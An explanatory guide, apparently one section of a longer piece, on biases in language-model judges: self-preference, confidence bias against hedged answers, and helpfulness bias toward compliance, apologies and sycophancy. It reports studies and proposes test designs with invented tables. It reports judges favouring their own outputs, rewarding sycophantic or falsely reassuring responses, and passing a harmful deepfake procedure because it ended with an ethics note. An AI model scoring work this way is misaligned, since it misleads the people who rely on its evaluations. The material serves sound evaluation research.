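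GPT-4 picked its own answer in 1,852 of the 1,960 comparisons where people had preferred it (0.945), and the rival's in 118 of the 278 where people had preferred the rival's (0.425). The difference between these rates, 0.520, is its bias, the highest of eight models. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5's answer was just a list, while GPT-4's began with an explanation that a language model can't see objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 picked its own.

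A judge that picks at random scores zero on this measure, which is an advantage over the DBG score. But human voters preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of these comparisons, so its 278 losses probably include many near-ties and careless votes, where even a fair judge would agree with people less often.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. In four of the six models they could test, the judge's choices depended on perplexity more than people's did. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. That is good evidence for familiarity in those models, but all six were weak open models from 2023 or earlier. The test left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to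 calculate its perplexity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also followed perplexity more than people did, but the data contained none of their own answers.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

An experimenter can change what the judge believes about the author without changing the text. This should change the score only if beliefs about authorship affect it. If familiarity affects the score, making another author's text more probable to the judge should raise that text's score. The two explanations overlap, because a judge could use familiarity as evidence of authorship.

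The newest evidence on familiarity comes from Awuni and colleagues, who tested four model families. On average, answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, and answers from other families about 4. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. No judge scored its own answers, so literal self-recognition can't explain the result. But this is a correlation, and something else could make an answer both more probable and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues also calculated perplexity from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

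Pombal and colleagues checked both explanations with nine open-weight judges, using their ratio of the rate at which a judge passes its own failures to the rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge took the code for its own and 0.72 when it did not. The difference could come from recognition, but a judge may also claim code because it sees nothing wrong with it. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), so familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias either. Capability bias could account for part of the rest. On the instruction-following and medical tests, the ratio in that quarter was close to 1, but most of these judges had shown little self-preference on those tests overall.

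How well models recognise their own text depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, code and safety questions. Models were more accurate when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. They often claimed to have written the text they thought was better. Their accuracy was close to perfect against much weaker writers and worse than chance against stronger ones. Preferring a text may therefore lead the judge to claim it, the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed. But when the two writers had equal ratings on a public leaderboard, 21 of 23 model configurations still beat chance in the paired format, so models have some ability to recognise their own text beyond judging its quality.

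St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognise their own text and then used them to rank answers on AlpacaEval. After the most effective training, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B moved its own up 0.45, while Llama 3.1 8B moved its own down in five of seven training conditions. When they trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up 1.14 places. Ranking is a different task from choosing between two texts, so the objection about similar questions is weaker here. The training may still have taught the models to prefer a style rather than an author. The results also show what a judge can learn from this training, which may differ from what a judge without it does.

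### Changing the words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, disguised the judge's answers by replacing two words with synonyms. The questions were multiple-choice and about long passages, and each answer gave an option and a reason. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. In these cases, the judge's tendency to claim an answer as its own was strongly correlated with its tendency to prefer it (r = 0.63).

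After the replacement, judges picked the right answer more often. Mistral Small improved from 26.8% to 33.5%, and three other judges in an additional test improved by about 3 points each. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. Both results are evidence against the possibility that judges improved because the replacement, which changed only their own answers, made the wording worse.

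The synonyms may not have worked by preventing recognition. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the change and 7.1% after, yet its accuracy improved the most of the four. Replacing a judge's chosen words tends to make the text less probable to it, so accuracy should also improve if the bias comes from familiarity. The method can reduce accuracy for some judges. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, six of nine judges became more accurate overall, but DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points.

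Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. This should have made the judge's own answer harder to recognize and the rival's more familiar, so self-preference should have fallen if either recognition or familiarity caused it. Instead, self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style was the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which would be capability bias. The judge may also have weakened the rival's correct answer while paraphrasing it, which is a risk whenever the judge does the rewriting.

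The results are more encouraging when a neutral model does the rewriting. Chen and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style. The score fell from 3.3% to 1.4% for the untuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and from 18.7% to 7.2% for the 8B version. Similarly, the preference for "students" fell by about half when Li and colleagues neutralised the style of the students' answers. However, a guessing judge's DBG score also falls if rewriting makes the two answers more equal in quality, which could account for some of the 8B model's improvement.

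### Changing the author's label

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor their own outputs when none of the prose is theirs. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. When selections weren't labeled as the judge's own or another's, the judges showed no overall self-preference. This result adjusts for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

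Chae and colleagues then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other label, while the actual source of the selection changed them by only 0.02. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the other label.

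The effect also appeared with ordinary prose. The models wrote 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

A judge's belief about who wrote a text can therefore change the score when the text stays the same, which familiarity can't explain. Chae and colleagues also argue that familiarity matters little in their task, since each model had recognisable habits of selection and still didn't favour its own selections. That argument is weaker because every model chose from the same sentences, which removed most of the differences in wording that perplexity would pick up. The experiment also doesn't show that judges form beliefs about authorship when nobody tells them who wrote the text.

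Labeling an answer with a model's name tests something different from labeling it "your own". In the medical study, adding correct author labels slightly reduced the average bias. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from judges made by three companies and "Gemini" lowered them, so scores can reflect a model's reputation. A judge may also not know which name is its own. An evaluator can test for label effects by trying both kinds of label on the same answers, rotating them so that every answer appears under each. In normal use, removing both is safest. Systems that revise their own work need particular care, because their prompts often call the draft "your previous answer".

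### Tastes that judges share

Judges can also agree on a style that people don't particularly like. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the model descriptions. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 36% of the time, while the five models chose them 77 to 95% of the time.

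Żatuchin then calculated how much more often models chose their own descriptions, after allowing for how appealing each writer's descriptions were and how much each judge liked model-written text. The difference was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so has a commercial interest in the question, but the calculation uses the original researchers' public data.

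This is compatible with the family preference of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found. Żatuchin's judges always compared a model's text with a person's, so a general preference for model-written prose could dominate their choices. When both texts come from models, much of that preference cancels out and smaller preferences matter more. The judges in the reanalysis also date from 2024 or earlier.

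The best-known shared preference is for length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three current judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how verbose models were. Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges seem to have relied mostly on length, while people may have paid more attention to unnecessary disclaimers and offers of further help.

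That gap is probably smaller than it looks. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses, and Contreras estimates the reliability of their verbosity scores at 0.31, where 1 would mean no noise. At that reliability, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). Correcting for this raises the correlation for people from 0.44 to about 0.79. Calling a long answer verbose is also not the same as rewarding it. When the judges rated responsiveness, a quality closer to helpfulness, their scores were only weakly related to length, exclamation marks and formatting such as headings and bullet points (correlations of at most 0.16).

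Evaluators therefore need to test how length and formatting affect scores on their own criteria. They can remove the headings and bullet points from an answer, or add sentences that repeat what it already says, and compare how much the judge's score changes with how much people's scores change. If every judge's score changes and people's scores don't, the judges share a stylistic preference. Replacing one judge with another won't remove that preference, and the medical study's comparisons between judges can't detect it.

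### A style-swap test

To measure a judge's preference for its own style, an evaluator can keep the content the same and change the prose:

1. Collect answers to the same questions from the judge's own model, A, and an unrelated model, C. Remove names and other signs of authorship.
2. Have a model from neither family rewrite every answer twice, once in A's style and once in C's, using several samples of each as a guide. Rewriting both ways matters because otherwise the comparison would be between an original and a paraphrase.
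3. Check that both versions make the same claims and are about the same length. Discard both if either fails.
4. Have A judge every version against the same opponent, an unaltered answer from a fourth model, in both orders.
5. Repeat with an outside judge and, on a sample, with people.

The invented results below show how often each version beat its opponent.

| Content | Style | Judge A | Outside judge | People |
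|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| A's | C's | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| C's | A's | 58% | 52% | 47% |
| C's | C's | 48% | 48% | 46% |

With the content fixed, A's style gains 10 points from judge A, 4 from the outside judge and 1 from people. Judge A's preference for its own style is therefore 6 points (10 − 4). Another 3 points (4 − 1) reflect a preference that the two judges share but people don't. With the style fixed, judge A also prefers A's content to C's by 8 points, while the outside judge and people prefer it by 5. The extra 3 points may be capability bias.

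Detecting differences this small takes a fairly large sample. If 30% of verdicts change between the two styles, the standard error of each 10-point shift is about 4 points with 200 questions and just under 2 with 1,000. A comparison between two judges includes the sampling error of both.

Judging in both orders also shows whether the judge's verdicts depend enough on the answers for the test to work. If position had no effect and the judge independently picked its preferred answer with probability p in each order, its two verdicts would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's verdicts reversed in 78.8% of the pairs that Awuni and colleagues gave it, so position must often have determined them. If the evaluator counts reversed verdicts as ties, they add nothing to the measured shift, so a small shift may hide a larger preference.

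The same test can help separate recognition from familiarity. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can calculate each version's perplexity and check whether the judge favors the version with lower perplexity, including when the content is C's. The evaluator can also ask the judge, in a fresh prompt, which version it wrote. If the judge favors lower-perplexity text even when it doesn't identify that text as its own, familiarity is the better explanation.

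### Errors that rewriting adds or removes

A rewriter can change the answer's quality along with its style. If it corrects a wrong figure only in the version written in C's style, that version should win more often, and the evaluator could miss or understate a preference for A's style. If it instead drops a condition from that version or turns "most patients" into "patients", the evaluator could overstate the preference. The rewriter should also keep words such as "probably", which can affect the score for a different reason.

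Programs can catch some of these changes. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle code, they ran the old and new versions on the same test cases and discarded the 2% whose output differed. This check would miss a bug that the test cases don't cover. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answers, but the restyling may still have removed an error in the working. For prose, a person who doesn't know which style is which should list the claims in each version and compare the lists. A model can do the first pass, but it shouldn't be the judge under test, which may miss the same errors again.

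The evaluator should also count the discarded answers by author and by style. If the rewriter mostly fails on C's long or technical answers, the remaining sample will contain C's easier ones, and the measured preference may not apply to the full evaluation.

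## Confidence bias: assertive answers over hedged ones

A judge has confidence bias if its verdict changes when only the stated certainty of an answer changes. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932" give the same date, so a judge checking the date should treat them the same.

A judge can be overconfident in its own verdicts without favouring confident answers. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right answer and a subtly wrong one and say how sure they were. GPT-4o was right in 49.7% of pairs, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 points on average.

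### Adding hedges to fixed answers

Dongryeol Lee and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the bias in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). In the pointwise part of their benchmark, EMBER, the judge gets a question, a reference answer and one output, and decides whether the output is correct. The 2,000 outputs came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, and people had already labelled them. In the pairwise part, the judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, without a reference answer, for 823 pairs.

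GPT-4o added either an emphatic phrase ("I am confident") or a hedge ("I'm not sure") to each answer, and people checked the results. The phrases were the 20 most common of each kind in language model output. The table shows how five judges evaluated GPT-4's 1,000 answers, 844 of which people had labelled correct. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Right answers passed: plain / emphatic / hedged | Wrong answers passed: plain / hedged | Overall pass rate: plain / hedged |
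|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 12.8% | 88% / 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% / 94.4% / 91.8% | 32.1% / 23.8% | 85% / 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.9% / 77.4% | 14.7% / 10.2% | 72% / 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.3% / 11.5% | 74% / 76% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 17.9% / 11.4% | 81% / 64% |

GPT-4o marked about one in four correct answers wrong when they were hedged, compared with one in 14 when they were stated plainly. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and graded hedged answers slightly more leniently. No judge accepted more correct answers when "I am confident" was added. Because these judges favored plain statements, "assertive" here means unhedged rather than emphatically certain.

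In the pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o chose the right answer 93.3% of the time when both answers were plain, 88.3% when only the right one was hedged, and 96.2% when only the wrong one was hedged. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8% when only the right answer was hedged, so it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

EMBER also tested a more realistic comparison, in which one, both or neither of the answers might be correct. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to its answers. Few real systems hedge every answer, but if the loss is proportional to the share of hedged answers, GPT-4o's win rate would fall to 50% once it hedged about 24% of them (8.6 of the 35.8 points lost).

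The phrasing barely affected human annotators. Nine people, three for each version, marked 100 answers against the reference, and their accuracy was 87.3% with plain answers, 87.3% with emphatic ones and 87.0% with hedged ones. Warning the model judges that such phrases might be deceptive, or asking them to reason first, reduced their bias but didn't remove it.

However, about one in seven of the hedges was "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer. People with a reference could look for the right name and ignore the rest. EMBER's pointwise figures may therefore overstate the effect of a mild hedge like "probably".

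### Two answers that are equally right

Datta and Baitalik (2026) used milder hedges in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* and got a very different pointwise result. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and each answer had an assertive and a hedged version, which makes 5,120 items. GPT-4o mini judged each item with a reference answer.

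A pilot with five questions had seemed to confirm EMBER. The judge accepted 95% of the right answers (19 of 20) when they were assertive and 60% (12 of 20) when they were hedged. Datta and Baitalik then read the errors and found that some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and enlarged the set, the gap disappeared. The judge accepted 99.84% of the assertive right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones, and its overall accuracy was 99.8%. Seven of the ten remaining errors came from a question that counted "Luna", another name for the Moon, as a wrong answer for the Moon.

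The pairwise results were much less reassuring.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never chose a wrong answer over a right one because of tone, but when both answers were right, tone decided nearly every comparison. The judge didn't have to pick a winner, because the prompt allowed ties, and it declared ties for most pairs in which both answers were wrong.

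The result comes from one judge, using one prompt, on short answers with a reference supplied. Assertive answers look more like the reference, so the judge may have been favoring the expected format. Datta and Baitalik acknowledge this possibility and don't claim a general bias against hedging.

The results of EMBER and the newer test can be reconciled. A mild hedge has little effect on a yes-or-no judgment of correctness when the judge has the answer and the wording is clear. EMBER's hedges were often stronger, and its answers were real model outputs rather than templates. EMBER's pairwise comparisons always included a wrong answer, so the judge could use correctness as well as tone. Datta and Baitalik removed that difference in correctness. A bias that hardly affects pass rates can therefore still decide a head-to-head comparison between two good systems, where many pairs are nearly tied.

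How much a judge favours assertive answers also depends on how it reaches its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, made one of two summaries more assertive without changing its content. With five small open models as judges, verdicts shifted towards the assertive summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when the judge answered directly. The shift grew to between 8 and 14 points when the judge first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It fell to between 0 and 2 points when the judge wrote notes with quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

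Part of that improvement comes from ties. When the two summaries were equivalent and unlabelled, the judges working from notes called a tie, the correct verdict, in 82 to 94% of cases, while the judges answering directly almost never did. But Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and a judge asked for reasons rather than evidence can easily praise an assertive tone as "accuracy".

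### What tie-breaking does to a ranking

Suppose two systems answer 100 questions equally well. One never hedges, and the other hedges on 30. If the judge prefers the assertive answer in all 30 of those pairs and the other 70 are ties that split evenly, the assertive system wins 30 + 35 = 65 comparisons and the other wins 35. In general, if a share h of one system's answers are hedged,

assertive system's win rate = h + (1 − h) / 2

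The hedging system would have to be more accurate than its rival to tie. It wins a pair when it is right and its rival is wrong, even if it hedges, as in the third row of the table above. To tie, it needs 15 such wins if they all fall among the 30 questions it hedges on, or 30 if they all fall among the other 70. A system could therefore be 10 points more accurate than its rival and still lose the comparison.

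Under pointwise judging with a reference, Datta and Baitalik's judge would give the two equally good systems almost the same score. With GPT-4o's rates from EMBER, the hedging system would lose about 5 points, because 30% of its answers would pass 64% of the time instead of 81%. An evaluator who needs pairwise verdicts can first have the judge check each answer separately for correctness, then count the pair as a tie if both pass, unless another stated criterion separates them.

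### Where the preference may come from

This bias may come from training chat models on human preferences. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from those preferences how to score responses. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and gave both versions to several reward models. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the version with the higher stated confidence, even when the original dataset had marked the response as the worse of a pair.

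A chat model trained with such a reward model is rewarded for sounding sure. If the same model is later used as a judge, it may also prefer answers that sound sure. This claim about judges is conjecture, because the experiment tested reward models, not chat models acting as judges. The experiment also used explicit confidence scores, and a judge might respond differently to "confidence: 9" than to an answer that leaves out "I think".

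Training on correctness alone can also make a model overconfident, even without any human preference for confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small Qwen and Gemma models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. This makes sense, because such a reward penalises confident wrong answers no more than hesitant ones. Rewards based on the Brier score do penalise them more, and models trained with those rewards were well calibrated. One Qwen model was an exception on one dataset, apparently because it often failed to follow the answer format.

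This second finding explains why candidates overstate their certainty, but not why judges favor overconfident answers. The two problems still reinforce each other, because a developer who uses a judge with confidence bias to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the version that hedges less, whether or not it is more accurate.

### When a hedge deserves a lower mark

A judge should grade hedging by whether the certainty in the wording matches the system's accuracy. A system that writes "I think 7 × 8 is 56" makes the reader check something it almost certainly gets right, so a slightly lower mark is fair if the evaluation is meant to reward useful answers. The same hedge would deserve credit on a question that the system gets wrong half the time.

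The Brier score makes this exact. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If a system is right with probability q and states p, its expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A system that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 on average if its stated confidence is always 70%, and 0.30 if it is always 100%.

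Suppose an evaluator reads a plain statement as 95% certainty and "I think" as 50%. A right answer then scores 0.0025 if plain and 0.25 if hedged, while a wrong answer scores 0.90 if plain and 0.25 if hedged (lower is better). Hedging therefore worsens the candidate's score by about 0.25 when the answer is right and improves it by about 0.65 when the answer is wrong.

Four of EMBER's five judges passed fewer hedged answers than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. When both answers were wrong in Datta and Baitalik's test, the judge usually called a tie, but when it picked one, it chose the assertive error about four times as often as the hedged one. A judge that valued calibration would have chosen the hedged error more often, so the preference for assertive answers is not just a crude way of rewarding well-calibrated systems.

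### How judges and people weigh caution against directness

Ordinary answers rarely differ only in a phrase such as "I think". Cautious answers often also say less and take fewer risks than direct ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such trade-offs in 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. They asked 21 open-weight judges which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, including hedging, confidence and calibration. They then fitted weights that predict each judge's overall choices from its answers about the attributes.

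When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which response hedged more in 89% of cases, counting only those where each judge's answer stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. They agreed on which response was better calibrated in only 62%. This is unsurprising, since a judge can see a hedge in the text but needs to know the answer to tell whether the hedge was justified.

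The weights suggest that hedging alone isn't a large influence on everyday comparisons. On a scale where the average attribute has a weight of 1, calibration had 1.94, confidence 0.83 and hedging 0.57. These weights measure the strength of each influence but not its direction. They probably also understate hedging, because some of its influence is counted under closely related attributes such as "uncertainty expression" and "qualification".

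Cao and colleagues also checked how each attribute related to the datasets' own labels, which came from people, models and benchmarks. The more confident response was labelled the winner 65.2% of the time, and the response with more hedging 54.3% of the time. Confident responses may win partly because they are more often right. But responses with more hedging also won more than half the time, so these labels don't show a general preference against hedging that judges could have learned.

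In a smaller part of the study, seven people judged 23 hand-picked pairs, nearly all of them chosen because the models disagreed. Three of these pairs set caution or candour against directness:

| Request | Cautious or candid response | Direct response | 21 judges | 7 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best home workout | says it depends on the person and suggests a doctor or trainer | lists exercises | 10 to 11 | 1 to 6 |
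| Care after a tooth extraction | sends the user to a professional | advises flossing and keeping the mouth moist | 13 to 8 | 2 to 4, one undecided |
| A reminder in 30 minutes | says it has no sense of time and offers help with setting an alarm | promises to remind the user | 10 to 11 | 3 to 4 |

In the first two cases, the people favoured the direct response more than the judges did. These cases don't establish that judges favour caution too much, because there are few of them and the responses differ in content as well as tone. The people also disagreed about whether an honest admission was better than a promise the assistant might be unable to keep, so there was no single human standard for the judges to match.

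An evaluator therefore has to decide how much weight to give caution and state it in the criteria. One way is to collect a separate judgment for each attribute and choose the weights, instead of leaving the trade-off to the judge. When Cao and colleagues learned the weights from each dataset's labels, average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Excluding one dataset in which style predicted the label almost perfectly, the gain was 4 points.

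### A four-cell test

To find out whether a judge has confidence bias, an evaluator can cross two factors, right or wrong and assertive or hedged:

1. Choose questions with gold labels, and write one right and one wrong answer to each.
2. Write every answer in an assertive and a hedged version, using hedges that the candidates really produce. Include both mild ones ("probably") and strong ones ("I'm not certain"), and report them separately.
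3. Have a fluent speaker of each language remove hedges that are unnatural, reverse the claim or amount to declining to answer.
4. Give the judge each version alone, and compare the marks within each pair of versions.
5. Give it the versions in pairs, in both orders and with ties allowed: both right, both wrong, and hedged right against assertive wrong. For comparison, include assertive right against assertive wrong.

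The pointwise marks distinguish three kinds of judge.

| Kind of judge | Effect of a hedge on a right answer | Effect of a hedge on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grades correctness only | none | none |
| Rewards calibration | lower mark | higher mark |
| Has confidence bias | lower mark | lower mark |

The effect of hedging needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers. In EMBER, Llama 3 8B passed 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers without hedging and 47.8% with it, but hedging also made the judge fail many more of the wrong answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell only from 70.9% to 67.5%, so an evaluator who looked at that figure alone would have missed most of the change.

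In the pairwise part, comparing the two right answers tests whether tone affects the judge's choice when both answers are correct. Comparing the hedged right answer with the assertive wrong one tests whether tone overrides correctness. Choosing the wrong answer in the second comparison counts as confidence bias only if the judge does so more often than when both answers are assertive. Otherwise, the judge may not know which answer is right, which is capability bias or general error.

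The four cells use artificial answers, so they can't show whether marks follow a real candidate's calibration. To check that, the evaluator groups the candidate's actual answers by how certain they sound and measures each group's accuracy against gold labels. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Tian and colleagues use for judges. It is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

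In this invented example, three candidates each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a plain statement again counts as 95% confidence and a hedge as 50%.

| Candidate | Plain answers right | Hedged answers right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges where it is often wrong | 66 of 70 | 14 of 30 | 1.5 points |
| Never hedges | 80 of 100 | none given | 15 points |
| Hedges at random | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 19.5 points |

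A judge that grades only correctness should score all three alike, and one asked to reward calibration should put the first on top. A judge with confidence bias will tend to favour the one that never hedges. The judge can't work out calibration from a single answer, because "I think" looks the same whether the system is usually right or usually wrong when it says this. If calibration matters to the evaluation, it is better to calculate it from the gold labels and report it beside the judge's score. The values of 95% and 50% are the evaluator's choice, so trying others is a useful check on whether the order holds.

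### Is the effect larger for the judge's own kind?

None of the experiments above shows whether confidence bias leads a judge to favour its own family. In EMBER's clearest case, the fall from 58.6% to 22.8%, a Llama model judged two GPT models, so favouritism towards the judge's own family can't explain the result. GPT judges in EMBER also marked GPT-4's answers, but New Bing ran on a GPT model too, so there was no unrelated candidate for comparison. Datta and Baitalik used templates that no candidate had written. On this evidence, confidence bias is a general judging error.

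An evaluator can test for an own-kind effect by running the four cells on answers from the judge's own model and from an unrelated one. If a hedge lowers the pass rate of right answers by 12 points for the unrelated model and by 5 for the judge's own, the judge's penalty for hedging is 7 points smaller for its own model's answers. Both sets must use the same hedges, because otherwise the difference may come from familiar phrasing, which is style bias.

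## Helpfulness bias: answers that look useful

A judge has helpfulness bias if it gives a response credit for appearing to serve the user when the task called for something else. It may prefer a response that complies, agrees or adds material to one that rightly refuses, asks a question, corrects a false premise or says "I don't know". It may also be too lenient, passing work that makes a good impression but fails the criterion. Evaluators need to test for these two tendencies separately, because a judge that catches every factual error may still penalize refusals.

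### How judges and users rate refusals

Evidence suggests that model judges are less harsh than people on refusals made on ethical grounds, which would not be expected if they simply favoured willing answers. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. A trained classifier identified ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no real-time data.

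The judges called far fewer ties than users did, so the table leaves ties out. It shows how often each kind of response won the remaining comparisons, calculated from the published win and loss rates.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won more than twice as often with the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, as with users, while technical refusals did about equally badly with all three. After Pasch controlled for length and the opponent's behaviour, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal, which admits a limitation, lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

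*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer judges. It used 27,734 pairs of responses from three datasets of human preferences to estimate how much particular differences between the two responses changed the chance of winning. Fulfilling an inappropriate request instead of refusing helped a response about 6 points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges than with people.

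These results show that judges don't always reward compliance more than people do, but not that judges rate refusals too highly. Votes don't establish whether a refusal was warranted, and Pasch takes no position on that. For example, a user who asked for something harmful has a reason to vote against a correct refusal.

Users' next actions aren't a gold label either. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which the same model had refused or answered nearly identical prompts. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no detectable effect. An operator may want to know about this drop, but a refusal can be right and still drive users away.

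Model judges may still rate refusals too low, even when they rate them higher than users do. GPT-4o picked the other response in 62% of the decided comparisons that involved an ethical refusal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when human annotators had disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, model judges tended to favour the response that complied.

### An apology in front of the same answer

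Judges can also favour a response that sounds like a refusal but still gives the full answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical, except that one began by apologising and saying that the chatbot could not respond. In one example, both responses contained a set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

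The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the two responses came from different models and only one model's responses carried the apology. The apology shifted the win rate by at most 15 points, and a closing offer of further help shifted it by at most 2.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a similar case with real outputs. Asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission, one model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the response because of that section.

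The features that earn undeserved credit therefore depend on the task. A judge may give too much credit for an apology or a warning in a safety evaluation, and for willingness to answer in an ordinary chat evaluation.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a sycophantic response to a truthful one, and that reward models trained on their preferences sometimes score the sycophantic response higher.

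Model judges may favor sycophantic answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses made to differ in how sycophantic they were. Judges preferred the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and reward models were close to people. Training on human preferences is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since reward models would then be expected to share the judges' preference. However, preferring agreement is an error only when the user is wrong, and the gap between judges and people doesn't show that the user was wrong.

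The criteria can also lead a judge to reward sycophancy. A judge told to value empathy may mark down a response that corrects the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a test for this. A model reads pairs of responses, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and predicts which one a judge who strongly prioritised a given value would choose. An evaluator can test each criterion this way before using it, then use the real judge to check any that the model predicts would favour sycophantic responses.

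### Charitable marking

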